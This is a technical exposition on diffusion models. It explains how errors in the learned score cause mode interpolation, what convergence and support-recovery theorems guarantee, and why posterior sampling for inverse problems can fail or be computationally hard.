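Errors in the learned score between modes (peaks of the density) become visible when the sampler stops between them. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points from three equally common Gaussians at 1, 2 and 3, each with standard deviation 0.05. They then generated 100 million samples. A perfect sampler would probably not produce a single sample more than six standard deviations from every centre, but the model produced enough to form a visible bridge between neighbouring modes. The researchers call this mode interpolation.

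The interpolated samples arose in the last 20 of the 1,000 sampling steps. At these low noise levels, the true score changes abruptly between two modes, while the learned score changes gradually. Replacing the learned score with the true score in the same sampler eliminated the interpolated samples, so the sampler's finite number of steps alone did not cause them.

A smooth score leaves samples in the gap because its denoiser has too small a slope there. At σ = 0.05, moving a point slightly away from the midpoint between two of these modes moves the ideal denoiser's estimate about 25 times as far in the same direction. The sampler moves points toward the estimate, so they leave the middle quickly. With a smaller slope, they leave more slowly, and some are still in the gap when the noise level reaches zero.

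More training data and more sampling steps both reduced the number of interpolated samples. Moving the third mode from 3 to 4 also made them rarer in the wider gap. Li and colleagues' poor results for distant clusters don't contradict this, because the two experiments measure different errors. As clusters move apart, fewer samples fall between them, but the model learns their proportions less accurately. In a square grid of 25 Gaussians, Aithal and colleagues found interpolation only between nearest neighbours.

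They found a similar effect in simple images. Each training image had three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon, and each shape appeared with probability one half. No training image contained the same shape twice, but about 5 per cent of the generated images did. This share grew rapidly when they repeatedly trained new models on the output of earlier ones. Based on a two-dimensional map of the network's internal representations, they attribute the duplicates to interpolation between those representations. This is weaker evidence than they had in one dimension, where they replaced the learned score with the true one.

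### What happens once a sampler is in the gap

In *Why Gaussian Diffusion Models Fail on Discrete Data*, Shabalin, Elistratov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can recover from a low-density region. They used artificial "sentences" of eight symbols from an alphabet of 16, with rules that allow 16,384 of the roughly four billion possible sequences. Each symbol corresponds to a point in the plane, so a sequence is a list of 16 numbers. Because the researchers knew every valid sequence, they could calculate the density of the noised data and the ideal denoiser exactly.

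Every sequence from the standard stochastic sampler was valid when it used the ideal denoiser, compared with 79 per cent when it used a trained network. Successful and failed runs looked the same for the first half of sampling, then separated when between 50 and 40 per cent of the noise schedule remained, just as the noised density began to split into many modes. After that, the failed runs passed through regions whose density was several orders of magnitude lower.

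To see whether low density caused the failures, Shabalin and colleagues put the sampler in such a region on purpose. They took two independently noised sequences, x⁽¹⁾ and x⁽²⁾, and started from

x_mid = (x⁽¹⁾ + x⁽²⁾)/√2.

Dividing by √2 keeps the noise at its normal variance, whereas dividing by 2, as for an ordinary midpoint, would halve it. The network therefore can't fail merely because the input is less noisy than expected.

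At high noise, before the modes separated, this starting point had the same density as an ordinary noised sequence and led to valid results just as often. After the modes separated, its density fell by many orders of magnitude and its share of valid results dropped toward zero, while the share for ordinary noised sequences approached 100 per cent.

The learned score causes the failure. The ideal denoiser would reach a valid sequence from almost any starting point, because its estimate is a weighted average of valid sequences, and nearly all the weight goes to one of them as the noise vanishes.

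A change to the sampler also supports this explanation. The modified sampler discards the current point at each step and adds fresh noise to the network's latest estimate. When the estimate is wrong, this gives a point of higher density than the standard step does. Switching to this sampler around the time the modes separate raised the share of valid sequences but made the results less varied.

Shabalin and colleagues expect the problem to be less severe for continuous data such as photographs, because clean images form a connected surface and a small error rarely leaves the sampler between isolated points. But some features of photographs are discrete, such as the number of fingers on a hand. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background, and some of the generated hands had missing fingers or as many as eight. Interpolation between modes is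 a plausible cause, but the true score of hand photographs is unknown, so the substitution test that identified the cause in one dimension can't be used here.

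## What the sampling theorems guarantee

Trained diffusion models usually generate good samples even though their scores can be badly wrong where data are sparse, and a family of theorems explains why. If the squared score error is small on average over the training marginals, the sampler takes fine enough steps, and its starting noise distribution is close to p_T, then its samples come from a distribution close to the training distribution. Score errors at some points do little harm because a sampler that is accurate elsewhere rarely reaches them.

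This argument holds only if the sampler's query points have nearly the same distribution as the training inputs. It no longer applies when a measurement, guidance or an unusual starting point moves the query points away from that distribution.

### The standard theorem

The theorems measure the gap between two distributions in two ways. The total variation distance TV(p, q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

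KL(p‖q) = E_{x∼p}[log(p(x)/q(x))],

averages the log-ratio of the two densities over samples from p. It is zero only when p and q are the same, and swapping p and q generally changes it. A small KL divergence implies a small total variation distance, because TV ≤ √(KL/2) (Pinsker's inequality).

Many earlier guarantees required the learned score to be accurate at every point, or excluded data with several well-separated peaks. *Sampling is as easy as learning the score* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2022) requires only that the score's mean squared error be small, and allows any number of peaks. Its theorem still assumes that the true score varies smoothly, and the required number of steps grows with the square of the true score's maximum rate of change.

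Benton, De Bortoli and colleagues (2023), in *Nearly d-Linear Convergence Bounds for Diffusion Models via Stochastic Localization*, dropped the smoothness assumption. They use the version of the noising process that shrinks the clean example by a factor e^(−t) and adds noise of variance 1 − e^(−2t). The data need only have a finite variance, which they rescale to 1 in every direction. Because the score can grow without limit as the noise vanishes, the sampler stops at a small time δ, and the theorem compares its output p̂ with the slightly noisy data distribution p_δ:

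KL(p_δ‖p̂) ≤ C (ε² + κ²dN + κdT + d e^(−2T)).

Here d is the number of dimensions, N is the number of steps, and C is a universal constant. Each step's length is at most κ and at most κ times the time remaining after the step.

The last term is the cost of starting from a standard Gaussian instead of p_T. For a small colour image with d = 3,072, it is about 0.003 at T = 7, before multiplication by C. The two middle terms come from taking finite steps, and with a suitable schedule they shrink roughly as d/N. The remaining term bounds the score error,

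Σ_k h_k E_{x∼p_{t_k}} ‖s_θ(x, t_k) − ∇log p_{t_k}(x)‖² ≤ ε²,

where h_k is the length of the step that starts at noise time t_k. Taking more steps doesn't reduce this term.

If the error were of order d/N, sampling large images would require far more steps than practitioners use. *Denoising diffusion probabilistic models are optimally adaptive to unknown low dimensionality* (Huang, Wei and Chen, 2024) proves that when the data lie near a set of lower dimension k, the number of steps a standard stochastic sampler needs grows with k instead of d. The paper cites an estimate of about 43 for the dimension of ImageNet. Its bound contains the same averaged score error.

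*From Score Learning to Discretized Sampling* (2026) notes that these guarantees hold only if the learned score reaches an accuracy fixed in advance. Reaching that accuracy may be the main difficulty. Some high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures are known to be computationally hard to learn, and Chen and colleagues point out that the scores of these mixtures must also be hard to learn, since an accurate score would make sampling easy.

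### Why the average runs over the training marginals

The score term comes from comparing whole sampling paths. In *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026), the convergence proofs generally bound the distance between two output distributions by the KL divergence between two distributions of paths. The calculation for the noising process without shrinkage goes as follows.

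1. Let P be the distribution of paths of the exact reverse process, started from p_T. Let P̂ be the distribution of the sampler's paths, which start from a Gaussian π and use the learned score. Over a short step that lowers the noise variance by u, the exact process moves from x to a Gaussian with mean x + u∇log p_t(x) and covariance uI. From the same x, the sampler moves to a Gaussian with mean x + u s_θ(x, t) and the same covariance.
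2. For two Gaussians with covariance uI, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2u. These means differ by u times the score error, so the step contributes (u/2)‖s_θ(x, t) − ∇log p_t(x)‖².
3. The divergence between the paths equals the divergence between the starting distributions plus the average of all these contributions. KL(P‖P̂) averages over its first argument, so the points x come from P. The exact reverse process has marginal p_t at time t, so x has distribution p_t.
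4. As the steps shrink, the sum becomes an integral over the noise variance:

KL(P‖P̂) = KL(p_T‖π) + ½ ∫ E_{x∼p_t} ‖s_θ(x, t) − ∇log p_t(x)‖² dσ_t².

Keeping only the endpoint of each path cannot increase the divergence, so the right-hand side also bounds KL(p_0‖p̂). Girsanov's theorem makes this calculation rigorous in continuous time. *Generative bootstrap processes* (2026) traces a bound of this form, with an integrated score error and a starting error, back to 2021.

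The integral is the denoising loss with a particular weight on each noise level, minus the part of the loss that no network can remove. Training therefore reduces the same quantity that the theorem requires to be small. If we swap the arguments and compute KL(P̂‖P), the average is instead over the sampler's query points, where the training loss doesn't measure the error.

When KL(P‖P̂) is small, the sampler's query points have nearly the right distribution. A region with probability 10⁻⁶ under p_t can receive at most 10⁻⁶ + √(KL/2) of the queries at that noise level. The sampler also starts from nearly the right distribution, so its first departures from the training marginals come from errors at points the exact process could also have reached. The failed runs that Shabalin and colleagues traced into low-density regions must have begun with such errors.

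### A large error in a small region

In the earlier example, a score error of length 100 in a region with one millionth of the probability adds 100² × 10⁻⁶ = 0.01 to the mean squared error. Suppose there is such a region at every noise level and the score is exact elsewhere. If σ runs from 0 to 1 and the starting distribution is exact, the integral gives a KL divergence of at most 0.005. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most 0.05.

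A tighter bound holds for this example. If one sampler uses the exact score and another uses the learned score, with the same random numbers, their paths are identical until they enter the bad region. With 1,000 steps, the chance that they enter it is at most 1,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.001, so the two output distributions are within 0.001 of each other. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the error, so it would be the same if the error were a billion instead of 100.

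Now suppose that a tenth of the query points fall in the same region. The mean squared error over the queries is then at least 0.1 × 100² = 1,000, which is 100,000 times as large. The bound is now useless, even though the network and its training loss haven't changed.

The same weakness affects models trained to generate x from an observation y. Zhu (2026), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Fully Discrete Conditional Diffusion Models*, gives a guarantee for such models that includes the cost of learning from n examples. Up to logarithmic factors, the total variation error is of order

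n^(−β/(d_x + d_y + 2β)),

where d_x and d_y are the dimensions of x and y, and β measures how smooth the conditional density is. With β = 2 and ten dimensions in total, one needs 128 times as many examples to halve this rate. The guarantee averages over observations, so an average error of 0.001 is compatible with complete failure on one observation in a thousand.

### When the target is a different distribution

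Let p be the training distribution, p̂ the distribution of the model's samples, and q the distribution that somebody actually wants. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, TV(p, q) ≤ TV(p, p̂) + TV(p̂, q), so

TV(p̂, q) ≥ TV(p, q) − TV(p̂, p).

In the earlier two-clinic example, the share of scans with a tumour rises from 10 to 50 per cent, so TV(p, q) is 0.4. A model within 0.05 of the training distribution in total variation is therefore at least 0.35 from the new clinic's distribution. If the training data follow N(0, 1) and the new data follow N(8, 1), TV(p, q) is 0.9999, and a model that fits the training distribution equally well is at least 0.94 from the new one.

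Better training raises this lower bound, and a model that fits p perfectly is exactly TV(p, q) from the target q. For a small shift, the bound can be negative and so give no information. This can happen if 1 per cent of new scans show an implant that never occurs in training and the model is only within 0.05 of p. Even then, the model could be closer to q than p is only if it generated implants by accident.

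Chen and colleagues note that total variation distance can't be meaningfully small when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, because a diffusion sampler's output spreads over the whole space. For data with bounded support, they stop the sampler early and use a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The same inequality, W(p̂, q) ≥ W(p, q) − W(p̂, p), holds for this distance. The Wasserstein distance between N(0, 1) and N(8, 1) is 8, so a model within 0.5 of the first is at least 7.5 from the second. These results apply to samples generated without a measurement, which would change the sampler's target distribution.

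### Returning to the data manifold

Support-recovery theorems give conditions under which every sample ends on the training support. They don't guarantee that samples are distributed correctly there, so a sampler can meet the conditions and still generate plausible outputs in the wrong proportions. Some of these theorems apply from any starting point, including points far outside the training marginals.

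The most recent such theorem comes from Alieva, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis*. For the usual stochastic sampler, they assume the following:

- The data lie on a smooth, compact surface M without boundary, which has fewer dimensions than the space around it.
- The density of the data on M has an upper bound and a positive lower bound.
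- For some fixed δ < ½, the learned score satisfies ‖s_θ(x, t) − ∇log p_t(x)‖ ≤ δ‖∇log p_t(x)‖ at every point x and every noise level t > 0.

The relative score error must therefore stay below 50 per cent everywhere. If it does, the distance between the sample and M goes to zero with probability one in continuous time, from any starting point. Near the end of sampling, this distance shrinks at least as fast as the noise level σ_t, up to a logarithmic factor.

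The proof tracks p_t(x_t)^(−β), a negative power of the density at the sampler's current position. Away from M, the density vanishes as the noise does, so this quantity would become infinite along any path that ended off M. Up to a positive factor, its expected rate of change is at most

(β − 1 + 2δ) ‖∇log p_t(x_t)‖² p_t(x_t)^(−β).

If δ is below one half, some small positive β makes the bracket negative or zero. The quantity then never increases on average. A positive quantity with this property converges to a finite limit with probability one, so the path must end on M.

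Alieva and colleagues also prove a version for finite steps, in which each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining time. The steps don't have to be small, and the distance to M falls exponentially with the number of steps as long as the relative error is below 100 per cent. The 50 per cent limit in continuous time may therefore come from the method of proof. When all the data sit at a single point, direct calculation shows that the continuous sampler reaches that point even if the learned score is only a tenth of the true one.

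With finite steps, sampling is hardest near points equally close to two parts of M, because a small move there changes which part the sampler moves toward. In a two-dimensional simulation with a trained network, the sampler needed more steps to come within 0.05 of M when it started near such points, and repeated runs from the same start ended far apart.

The condition on the score allows large errors where the true score is large, but no error where it is zero. At a distance of 1 from M and a noise level of 0.01, the true score has a length of about 10,000, so an error of almost 5,000 is acceptable. But every noised density has a peak, where the true score is zero, and the learned score must be exactly zero there too. The same is true at a balance point between two modes. A network that misplaces such a point even slightly violates the condition.

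A low training loss does not guarantee that an error bound holds everywhere. For example, the near-optimal estimator of Zhang and colleagues returns zero where examples are too sparse. This barely affects its average error, but its relative error there is exactly 100 per cent, which is too large for either version of the theorem. Alieva and colleagues can allow any starting point because they assume the score is reasonably accurate even in regions where the network had no examples.

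### The right support with the wrong probabilities

Pidstrigach (2022), in *Score-Based Generative Models Detect Manifolds*, had already proved support recovery under a different condition, which limits the absolute error instead of the relative one. In the notation used here, it is enough that

E[exp(½ ∫ ‖s_θ(x_t, t) − ∇log p_t(x_t)‖² dσ_t²)] < ∞,

where the average runs over the sampler's paths. If the starting noise also has positive density everywhere, the samples and the data then give zero probability to exactly the same sets, so their supports are the same. Any error that stays below some constant meets this condition, however large the constant.

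Pidstrigach's condition allows a small error at the peak of a density, where Alieva and colleagues allow none. However, their condition allows errors that grow in proportion to a diverging score, which can make the exponential average in Pidstrigach's condition infinite. A small mean squared error doesn't guarantee that this average is finite either. For example, if the integral of the squared error exceeds r with probability 1/r³ for every r ≥ 1, its mean is at most 1.5, but the mean of its exponential is infinite.

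Pidstrigach demonstrated the result on data spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. He added a constant downward error of length 1 to the exact score and started the sampler from noise centred 1.5 units too far to the right. The samples still landed on the circle, but they gathered on its lower right.

He then repeated the test with the empirical score of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, adding 1 to each of its 3,072 components. The sampler produced near-copies of training images, but mostly of white ones. Subtracting 1 gave mostly black ones.

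In this second test, the recovered support was the training set, so the model had memorised the images. Pidstrigach concludes that a model can generate new images only if the difference between its score and the empirical score is unbounded. In a pretrained CIFAR-10 network, that difference grew sharply toward the end of sampling. A useful model must therefore sample from a set larger than its training set. Proving that this larger set is the population's support would require a bound on the network's error relative to the population's score, but nobody knows that score for photographs.

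Liao (2026), in *Terminal Localization of Empirical Reverse Diffusions under Singular Score Errors*, gives one sufficient condition for the sampler to end at a training example when the training set is finite. If the denoiser's error along the sampler's own path stays within a bound that shrinks to zero with the noise, the path ends at a training example with probability one from any start, and every example has a positive chance of being the endpoint. Liao notes that a bound on the mean squared error under the training marginals does not imply this condition.

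An error in the score can change how often the sampler reaches each training point. In one of Liao's examples, the training set consists of −1 and 1 in equal proportions. The sampler uses the score for a mixture with weights of ¼ and ¾ during the first half of sampling, then switches to the correct score. It still ends only at −1 or 1, but it reaches 1 with probability 0.565 instead of 0.5. The error in the score never exceeds 0.52, and the total variation distance between the sampler's output and the training set is about 0.065.

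Support recovery can also fail when the denoiser error is very small. Liao constructs cases in which the denoiser is off by a small constant c near the end of sampling, and with high probability the sample ends at a distance c from a training example. The score error then grows as c/σ². The condition of Alieva and colleagues excludes these cases, because the true score is nearly zero close to a training example, which makes the relative error huge. Real denoisers may well have this kind of leftover error. At very low noise, the portrait denoiser tested by Pavlova and Wei moved images further from the clean originals.

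### Guidance with exact scores

*On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance* (Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy, 2026) proves that, with exact scores, guidance doesn't push samples off the support under certain conditions, even though it changes the score. The data must be a mixture of components, one for each label. Each component occupies a compact convex set with a non-empty interior, and the sets don't overlap. The component with the desired label has positive weight, and its density stays above a positive constant on its set. For any guidance strength ω ≥ 1 and any starting point, both the deterministic and the stochastic sampler then converge to the set with the desired label, the stochastic one with probability one.

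To see how this works, write D for the ideal denoiser without the label and D_c for the one with it. Guidance replaces the usual estimate of the clean signal with

D_c + (ω − 1)(D_c − D).

Suppose the components occupy the intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, and the desired label belongs to the right-hand one. At low noise, for a point at −1.5 and ω = 3, the denoiser without the label returns about −1.5, and the one with the label returns about 1, the nearest point of the right-hand interval. The guided estimate is about 1 + 2 × 2.5 = 6, far outside both intervals.

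A deterministic step that halves the noise level moves the point halfway there, to 2.25. At 2.25, both denoisers return about 2, so the extra term vanishes and the sampler moves back to the edge of the right-hand interval. The final sample has the correct label, but guidance has affected where in the interval it ends.

Cao and colleagues prove the same result for finite steps, if the steps are small enough. Stronger guidance may require smaller steps, which could explain some of the distorted images practitioners get at high guidance. In two-dimensional simulations, samples also reached the right component when its shape was not convex, a case the proof doesn't cover.

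The result extends to learned scores if their errors have a uniform bound. Cao and colleagues leave open what happens when the errors are small only in mean square, the case that corresponds to training. Guided samples don't follow the training marginals at intermediate noise levels, so a small average error under those marginals doesn't guarantee a small error at the points the guided sampler visits. The problem appears in step 3 of the path calculation, where the average for a guided sampler is taken over guided paths.

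Guidance can also amplify errors in the scores. At ω = 5, errors of length 0.1 in both the labelled and unlabelled scores can add up to an error of 5 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.9.

### Signals beyond the old support

Support recovery is useful when the true signal lies on the training support. But the training data might lie on a circle, with the true signal 0.5 away from it. Given a slightly noisy copy of that signal, a sampler that meets the conditions of Alieva and colleagues produces an output on the circle with probability one. The output is therefore at least 0.5 from the true signal, no matter how accurate the score is or how long the sampler runs.

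The model trained on dogs reconstructed human faces and galaxies using the deterministic sampler. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Alieva and colleagues, which requires fresh noise during sampling. With a more random sampler, the outputs drifted toward dogs, as one would expect if they were returning to the training support.

The mean-squared-error theorem doesn't help with such signals either, because it only bounds the distance to the training distribution. None of these theorems gives a reason to expect a correct sample outside the training support. The sampler would produce one only if its score happened to extrapolate correctly or a measurement kept the sample away from the training data.

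## How an observation takes the sampler away from its training distribution

Unconditional sampling works because the sampler's query points have nearly the same distribution as the training inputs. Conditioning on an observation y changes the distribution of the query points. At each noise level, an exact posterior sampler visits points from p_t(x_t | y), the distribution of the noised signal given y. These points can be concentrated in a small part of the region covered by the training distribution p_t. If the learned score is inaccurate in that part, the sampler repeatedly uses inaccurate scores.

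### Typical and untypical observations

Let e_t(x) = ‖s_θ(x, t) − ∇log p_t(x)‖² be the squared score error at a point. The posterior score is the prior score plus a measurement term. If the measurement term is exact, e_t(x) is also the squared error of the posterior score, and its average for one observation is

E_t(y) = ∫ e_t(x) p_t(x | y) dx.

Suppose the observations come from the model's own distribution p(y). Averaging p_t(x | y) over them gives back p_t(x), so

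∫ E_t(y) p(y) dy = ∫ e_t(x) p_t(x) dx.

The right-hand side is the ordinary score error, which training minimises. Xun and colleagues use this identity for clean signals, and the same argument works at every noise level. Together with the earlier path calculation, the identity implies that, on average over typical observations, a sampler with an exact measurement term would be about as accurate as the unconditional sampler.

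The error can be very large for some observations even when the average over observations is small. In the earlier example, a score error of length 100 in a region with one millionth of the probability gave a mean squared error of 0.01. If the posterior for some observation puts half its mass on that region, the mean squared error for that observation is ½ × 100² = 5,000. Such observations have a total probability of at most two in a million under p(y), because the region's probability is one in a million.

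Under another distribution of observations q(y), they may be common. The average error is then

∫ E_t(y) q(y) dy = ∫ E_t(y) [q(y)/p(y)] p(y) dy,

so the contribution of each observation is multiplied by q(y)/p(y), which has no upper bound. If one in a thousand of a new clinic's observations is of the bad kind, the average error rises from 0.01 to at least 5.

### The points that DPS visits

Real samplers have only an approximate measurement term, and the approximation can move the query points even when the prior is correct and the observation is ordinary. Suppose the clean data follow N(0, 1) and an instrument with noise variance 0.04 reads y = 2. At σ = 2, the training marginal is N(0, 5), and the exact posterior marginal has mean 1.9 and variance 4.0. With the denoised estimate x_t/5, the score that DPS follows is

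−x_t/5 + (2 − x_t/5)/(5 × 0.04) = 10 − 1.2x_t.

This is the score of a Gaussian with mean 8.3 and variance 0.83. A sampler that converged to this distribution would query the network 3.7 standard deviations from the centre of the training marginal. The actual displacement is smaller because DPS doesn't stay at one noise level long enough to converge, and users usually manually reduce the strength of its guidance.

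*When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (Burns and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies such errors with a finite set of examples as the prior, so that the posterior can be computed at intermediate noise levels. Depending on its strength setting, DPS gave the measurement too much or too little weight at those levels. Some of its samples came from peaks of the prior that contradict the measurement, and others fitted the measurement but were implausible under the prior. Methods that replace the single denoised estimate with a Gaussian tended to settle on a peak of the prior too early, which gave the posterior's peaks the wrong proportions. These errors occurred even when the instrument was linear, the noise was Gaussian and the posterior had one peak, as long as the prior had several.

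### Why Langevin dynamics needs a more accurate score

Langevin dynamics avoids the difficulty of computing the measurement term by working only with clean signals. With exact scores, the method converges quickly if the posterior is strongly log-concave, meaning that its log-density curves downward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. But it can start at an arbitrary point, where the estimated score may be inaccurate even if its average error under the target distribution is small.

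Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Langevin Dynamics to Score Function Error*, give an example whose target is a d-dimensional Gaussian with identity covariance and a mean 7√d from the origin. The sampler starts from N(0, I). The learned score is exact at distances above 5√d from the origin, but within 4√d it points to the origin instead of the target's mean. Nearly all of the target's probability lies about 7√d from the origin, so the average of any fixed power of the score error is exponentially small in d. But the sampler starts about √d from the origin, where the score is wrong, and takes exponentially long to leave that region. Until then, the total variation distance between its distribution and the target is almost 1.

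Unconditional diffusion avoids this problem because it starts from noise that resembles its training inputs, and its query points then stay close to the training marginals.

Langevin dynamics can tolerate a learned score if large errors are exponentially rare. *Convergence of the Inexact Langevin Algorithm in KL Divergence* (2022) measures the error by

(1/r) log E_p[exp(r‖s_θ(x) − ∇log p(x)‖²)]

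for some r > 0, and proves convergence for a class of distributions on which exact Langevin dynamics is fast. With r = 1, the one-in-a-million example scores about 9,986 on this measure, compared with a mean squared error of 0.01. To bring the measure down to 0.01 as well, the bad region's probability would have to be about e^(−10,000).

A good starting distribution can partly replace this condition. *Convergence for score-based generative modeling with polynomial complexity* (2022) proves that a small mean squared error is enough if the starting distribution p̂ is close to the target p in χ² divergence (the variance of the density ratio p̂/p under p). The sampler must also stop after a moderate time, because a longer run can take it arbitrarily far from the target.

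Training examples can be a bad place to start Langevin dynamics. Cao, Chen and colleagues construct a score that is accurate on average but has, in effect, memorised its training examples. When started from those examples, the dynamics stay far from the target. They recommend starting from examples that were not used in training.

### Why posterior sampling can be computationally hard

An accurate prior score doesn't guarantee fast posterior sampling. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and much of cryptography also assumes they exist.

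A simple version of the argument uses a one-way permutation f, which maps bit strings one-to-one onto strings of the same length. Each signal consists of a random string s followed by f(s), so it is easy to draw by choosing s and computing f(s). Suppose the instrument records only the second half, with a little noise. Exactly one s fits the measurement, and a posterior sample would reveal it, so a fast posterior sampler would invert f quickly.

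This version has a gap because the score might itself be infeasible to compute, in which case no diffusion model could learn the prior. At medium noise, a noised signal could have come from many different strings, and the score averages over all of them.

Gupta and colleagues close the gap by encoding each bit of f(s) in a number drawn from a Gaussian restricted to an evenly spaced grid. The bit determines whether the grid is shifted by half a spacing. At high noise, the shift is hidden and the distribution has a simple score. At low noise, the nearest grid points reveal the bits, so the score is easy to compute. A neural network of moderate size can approximate the score at every noise level that matters, and unconditional sampling is provably fast.

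The difficulty must therefore come from the measurement term. It arises even for typical observations from p(y), so it doesn't require a distribution shift.

Rejection sampling gives accurate posterior samples by drawing from the prior until a sample matches the measurement, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of measurements. If the measurement fixes 100 random bits, a match takes about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, draws. Gupta and colleagues show that if some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, no general method can be much faster.

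### Approaching the posterior in short steps

Real images are probably much easier than this artificial distribution. Xun and colleagues prove that posterior sampling takes polynomial time for linear measurements with Gaussian noise when the prior is strongly log-concave and its score varies smoothly. They require the fourth-moment error,

(E_{p_t} ‖s_θ(x, t) − ∇log p_t(x)‖⁴)^(1/4),

to be small at every noise level. In the one-in-a-million example, this quantity is 3.2. The root mean squared error is 0.1, and the square root of the exponential measure is about 100, so the fourth-moment condition lies between the other two.

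Their algorithm combines the two kinds of sampler:

1. Add extra noise to the measurement to make a sequence y_1, …, y_N in which the noise decreases and y_N is the actual measurement.
2. Draw a sample from the prior with the ordinary diffusion sampler. Since y_1 is too noisy to change the prior much, this is nearly a sample from p(x | y_1).
3. Run Langevin dynamics for a short time toward p(x | y_2), then toward p(x | y_3), and so on up to the actual measurement.

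This gradual approach is called annealing. Averaged over observations, the points at the start and end of a single long run from the prior to the posterior would follow p, but the points in between would not. Xun and colleagues illustrate this with a prior N(0, 1) and an instrument with noise variance 0.01. Midway through the run, a point is roughly the average of its starting value and an independent value near the true signal. This averaging roughly halves the variance, to about 0.505. With 3,072 such coordinates, the typical length of a query point drops from 55 to 39. The lengths of prior samples vary by only about 0.7, so no training set would contain an example that short.

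In this Gaussian case, the variance dips during each step by at most half of that step's reduction in posterior variance. Dividing the run into 100 equal steps therefore shrinks the dip from 0.495 to 0.005, and a dip of 0.005 changes the length by only 0.14.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows why this makes a fourth-moment bound useful. If the query points follow p̂ instead of p, and e is the squared score error, then

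E_p̂[e] ≤ √(1 + χ²(p̂‖p)) × √(E_p[e²]).

The last factor is the square root of the error's fourth moment. In the 3,072-dimensional example, the factor in front of it is at most 1.02 with 100 steps and more than 10⁹³ with a single run. The steps therefore keep the query points where training controls the error, provided the observations are typical of p(y).

Log-concavity rules out priors with several separate peaks. A second theorem requires only approximate log-concavity near the true signal, but it also requires a rough estimate of that signal. For example, if points are spread around a slightly blurred circle, their density is far from log-concave near the centre but nearly log-concave in the band where the data lie. A rough estimate also solves the simple one-way example. If the estimate is within distance 1/3 of the truth, rounding its first half to the nearest bits gives s without inverting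 the one-way function.

The rough estimate, or warm start, may lie far from the training data. The algorithm therefore adds noise to it and runs the diffusion sampler to draw a nearby signal from the prior before it uses the measurement. This way it never evaluates the clean score at the rough estimate.

Xun and colleagues ran the annealed stage starting from DPS reconstructions of 1,000 face images. More time in this stage brought the results closer to the true images but worsened their Fréchet inception distance. For inpainting, the results were better than DPS's on both measures when the steps were small enough.

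### A guarantee for one observation

The guarantees of Xun and colleagues are averages over observations. *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (Chang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the error for a single fixed observation y. Its theorem covers nonlinear forward operators under conditions on smoothness, growth and tails, and requires only that the clean prior score have a small mean squared error. At each noise level, an inner Langevin run draws clean signals given both x_t and y, and the sampler averages them to estimate the posterior score. At low noise, x_t restricts the clean signal so tightly that the inner run has a log-concave target.

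How accurate the prior score must be depends on a condition number,

κ_y = max_x p(y | x) / p(y),

which is the largest factor by which observing y can raise the prior density at any point. It follows that the clean score error under the posterior is at most κ_y times the ordinary one. With the prior N(0, 1) and noise variance 0.04, κ_y is about 5 at y = 0, 35 at y = 2 and 10¹⁴ at y = 8. The theorem's error limit for the prior score shrinks as κ_y grows, and it also shrinks exponentially with the length of the inner run. So the theorem covers each observation separately, but no single level of score accuracy is enough for all of them.

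The theorem allows a posterior with several peaks, but its conditions can limit how far apart they are. For example, suppose that in a direction the instrument doesn't measure, the signal follows an equal mixture of two Gaussians, each with standard deviation s. The mixture has two peaks only if the centres are more than 2s apart, and the conditions require them to be less than about 2.24s apart.

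With a prior trained on faces, the method achieved a higher PSNR than DPS on small face images: 26.4 versus 24.4 decibels for Gaussian blur, and 28.4 versus 21.0 decibels for a nonlinear blur.

### Three kinds of odd observation

An observation can be improbable under p(y) for different reasons, and the correct reconstruction depends on which one applies. Suppose the prior is N(0, 1), the instrument has noise variance 0.04, and it reads y = 8.

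| Reason for the reading | Correct posterior mean |
|---|---|
| A rare but valid signal | 7.7 |
| A contaminated reading that carries no information | 0 |
| True signals follow N(8, 1), which the prior misses | 8.0 |

The reading is the same in all three cases, so only outside knowledge or further measurements can tell them apart.

For a rare but valid signal, the exact posterior is correct, but the learned score may be inaccurate. Here the posterior is concentrated near 7.7, where no realistic training set drawn from N(0, 1) would have examples.

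Contamination means that the assumed noise model is wrong, for example because a few detector pixels return huge values. In *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove that, for linear instruments, the KL divergence between the DPS output distributions with and without a measurement error is at most a constant times the squared size of the error. This limits the effect of small errors, but the bound grows without limit as outliers get larger.

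Their remedy is to give each component of the measurement a weight

w(r) = 1/√(1 + r²/c²),

where r is the difference between the measured value and the value predicted from the current denoised estimate. The threshold c adapts to the typical size of these differences at each step. With noise variance 1 and c = 1, a difference of 100 normally exerts a pull of 100, but the weighting reduces it to about 0.5. This gives a bound on the change in the output that holds for every possible measurement.

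Yang and colleagues tested the method on inverse scattering, which reconstructs an object from the way it scatters waves:

| Measurement noise | DPS, PSNR in decibels | Robust DPS, PSNR in decibels |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, as assumed | 26.3 | 26.0 |
| Heavy-tailed | 21.5 | 23.8 |
| With outliers | 19.4 | 25.2 |

Heavy-tailed noise benefits less, probably because its moderately large errors are harder to tell from normal noise.

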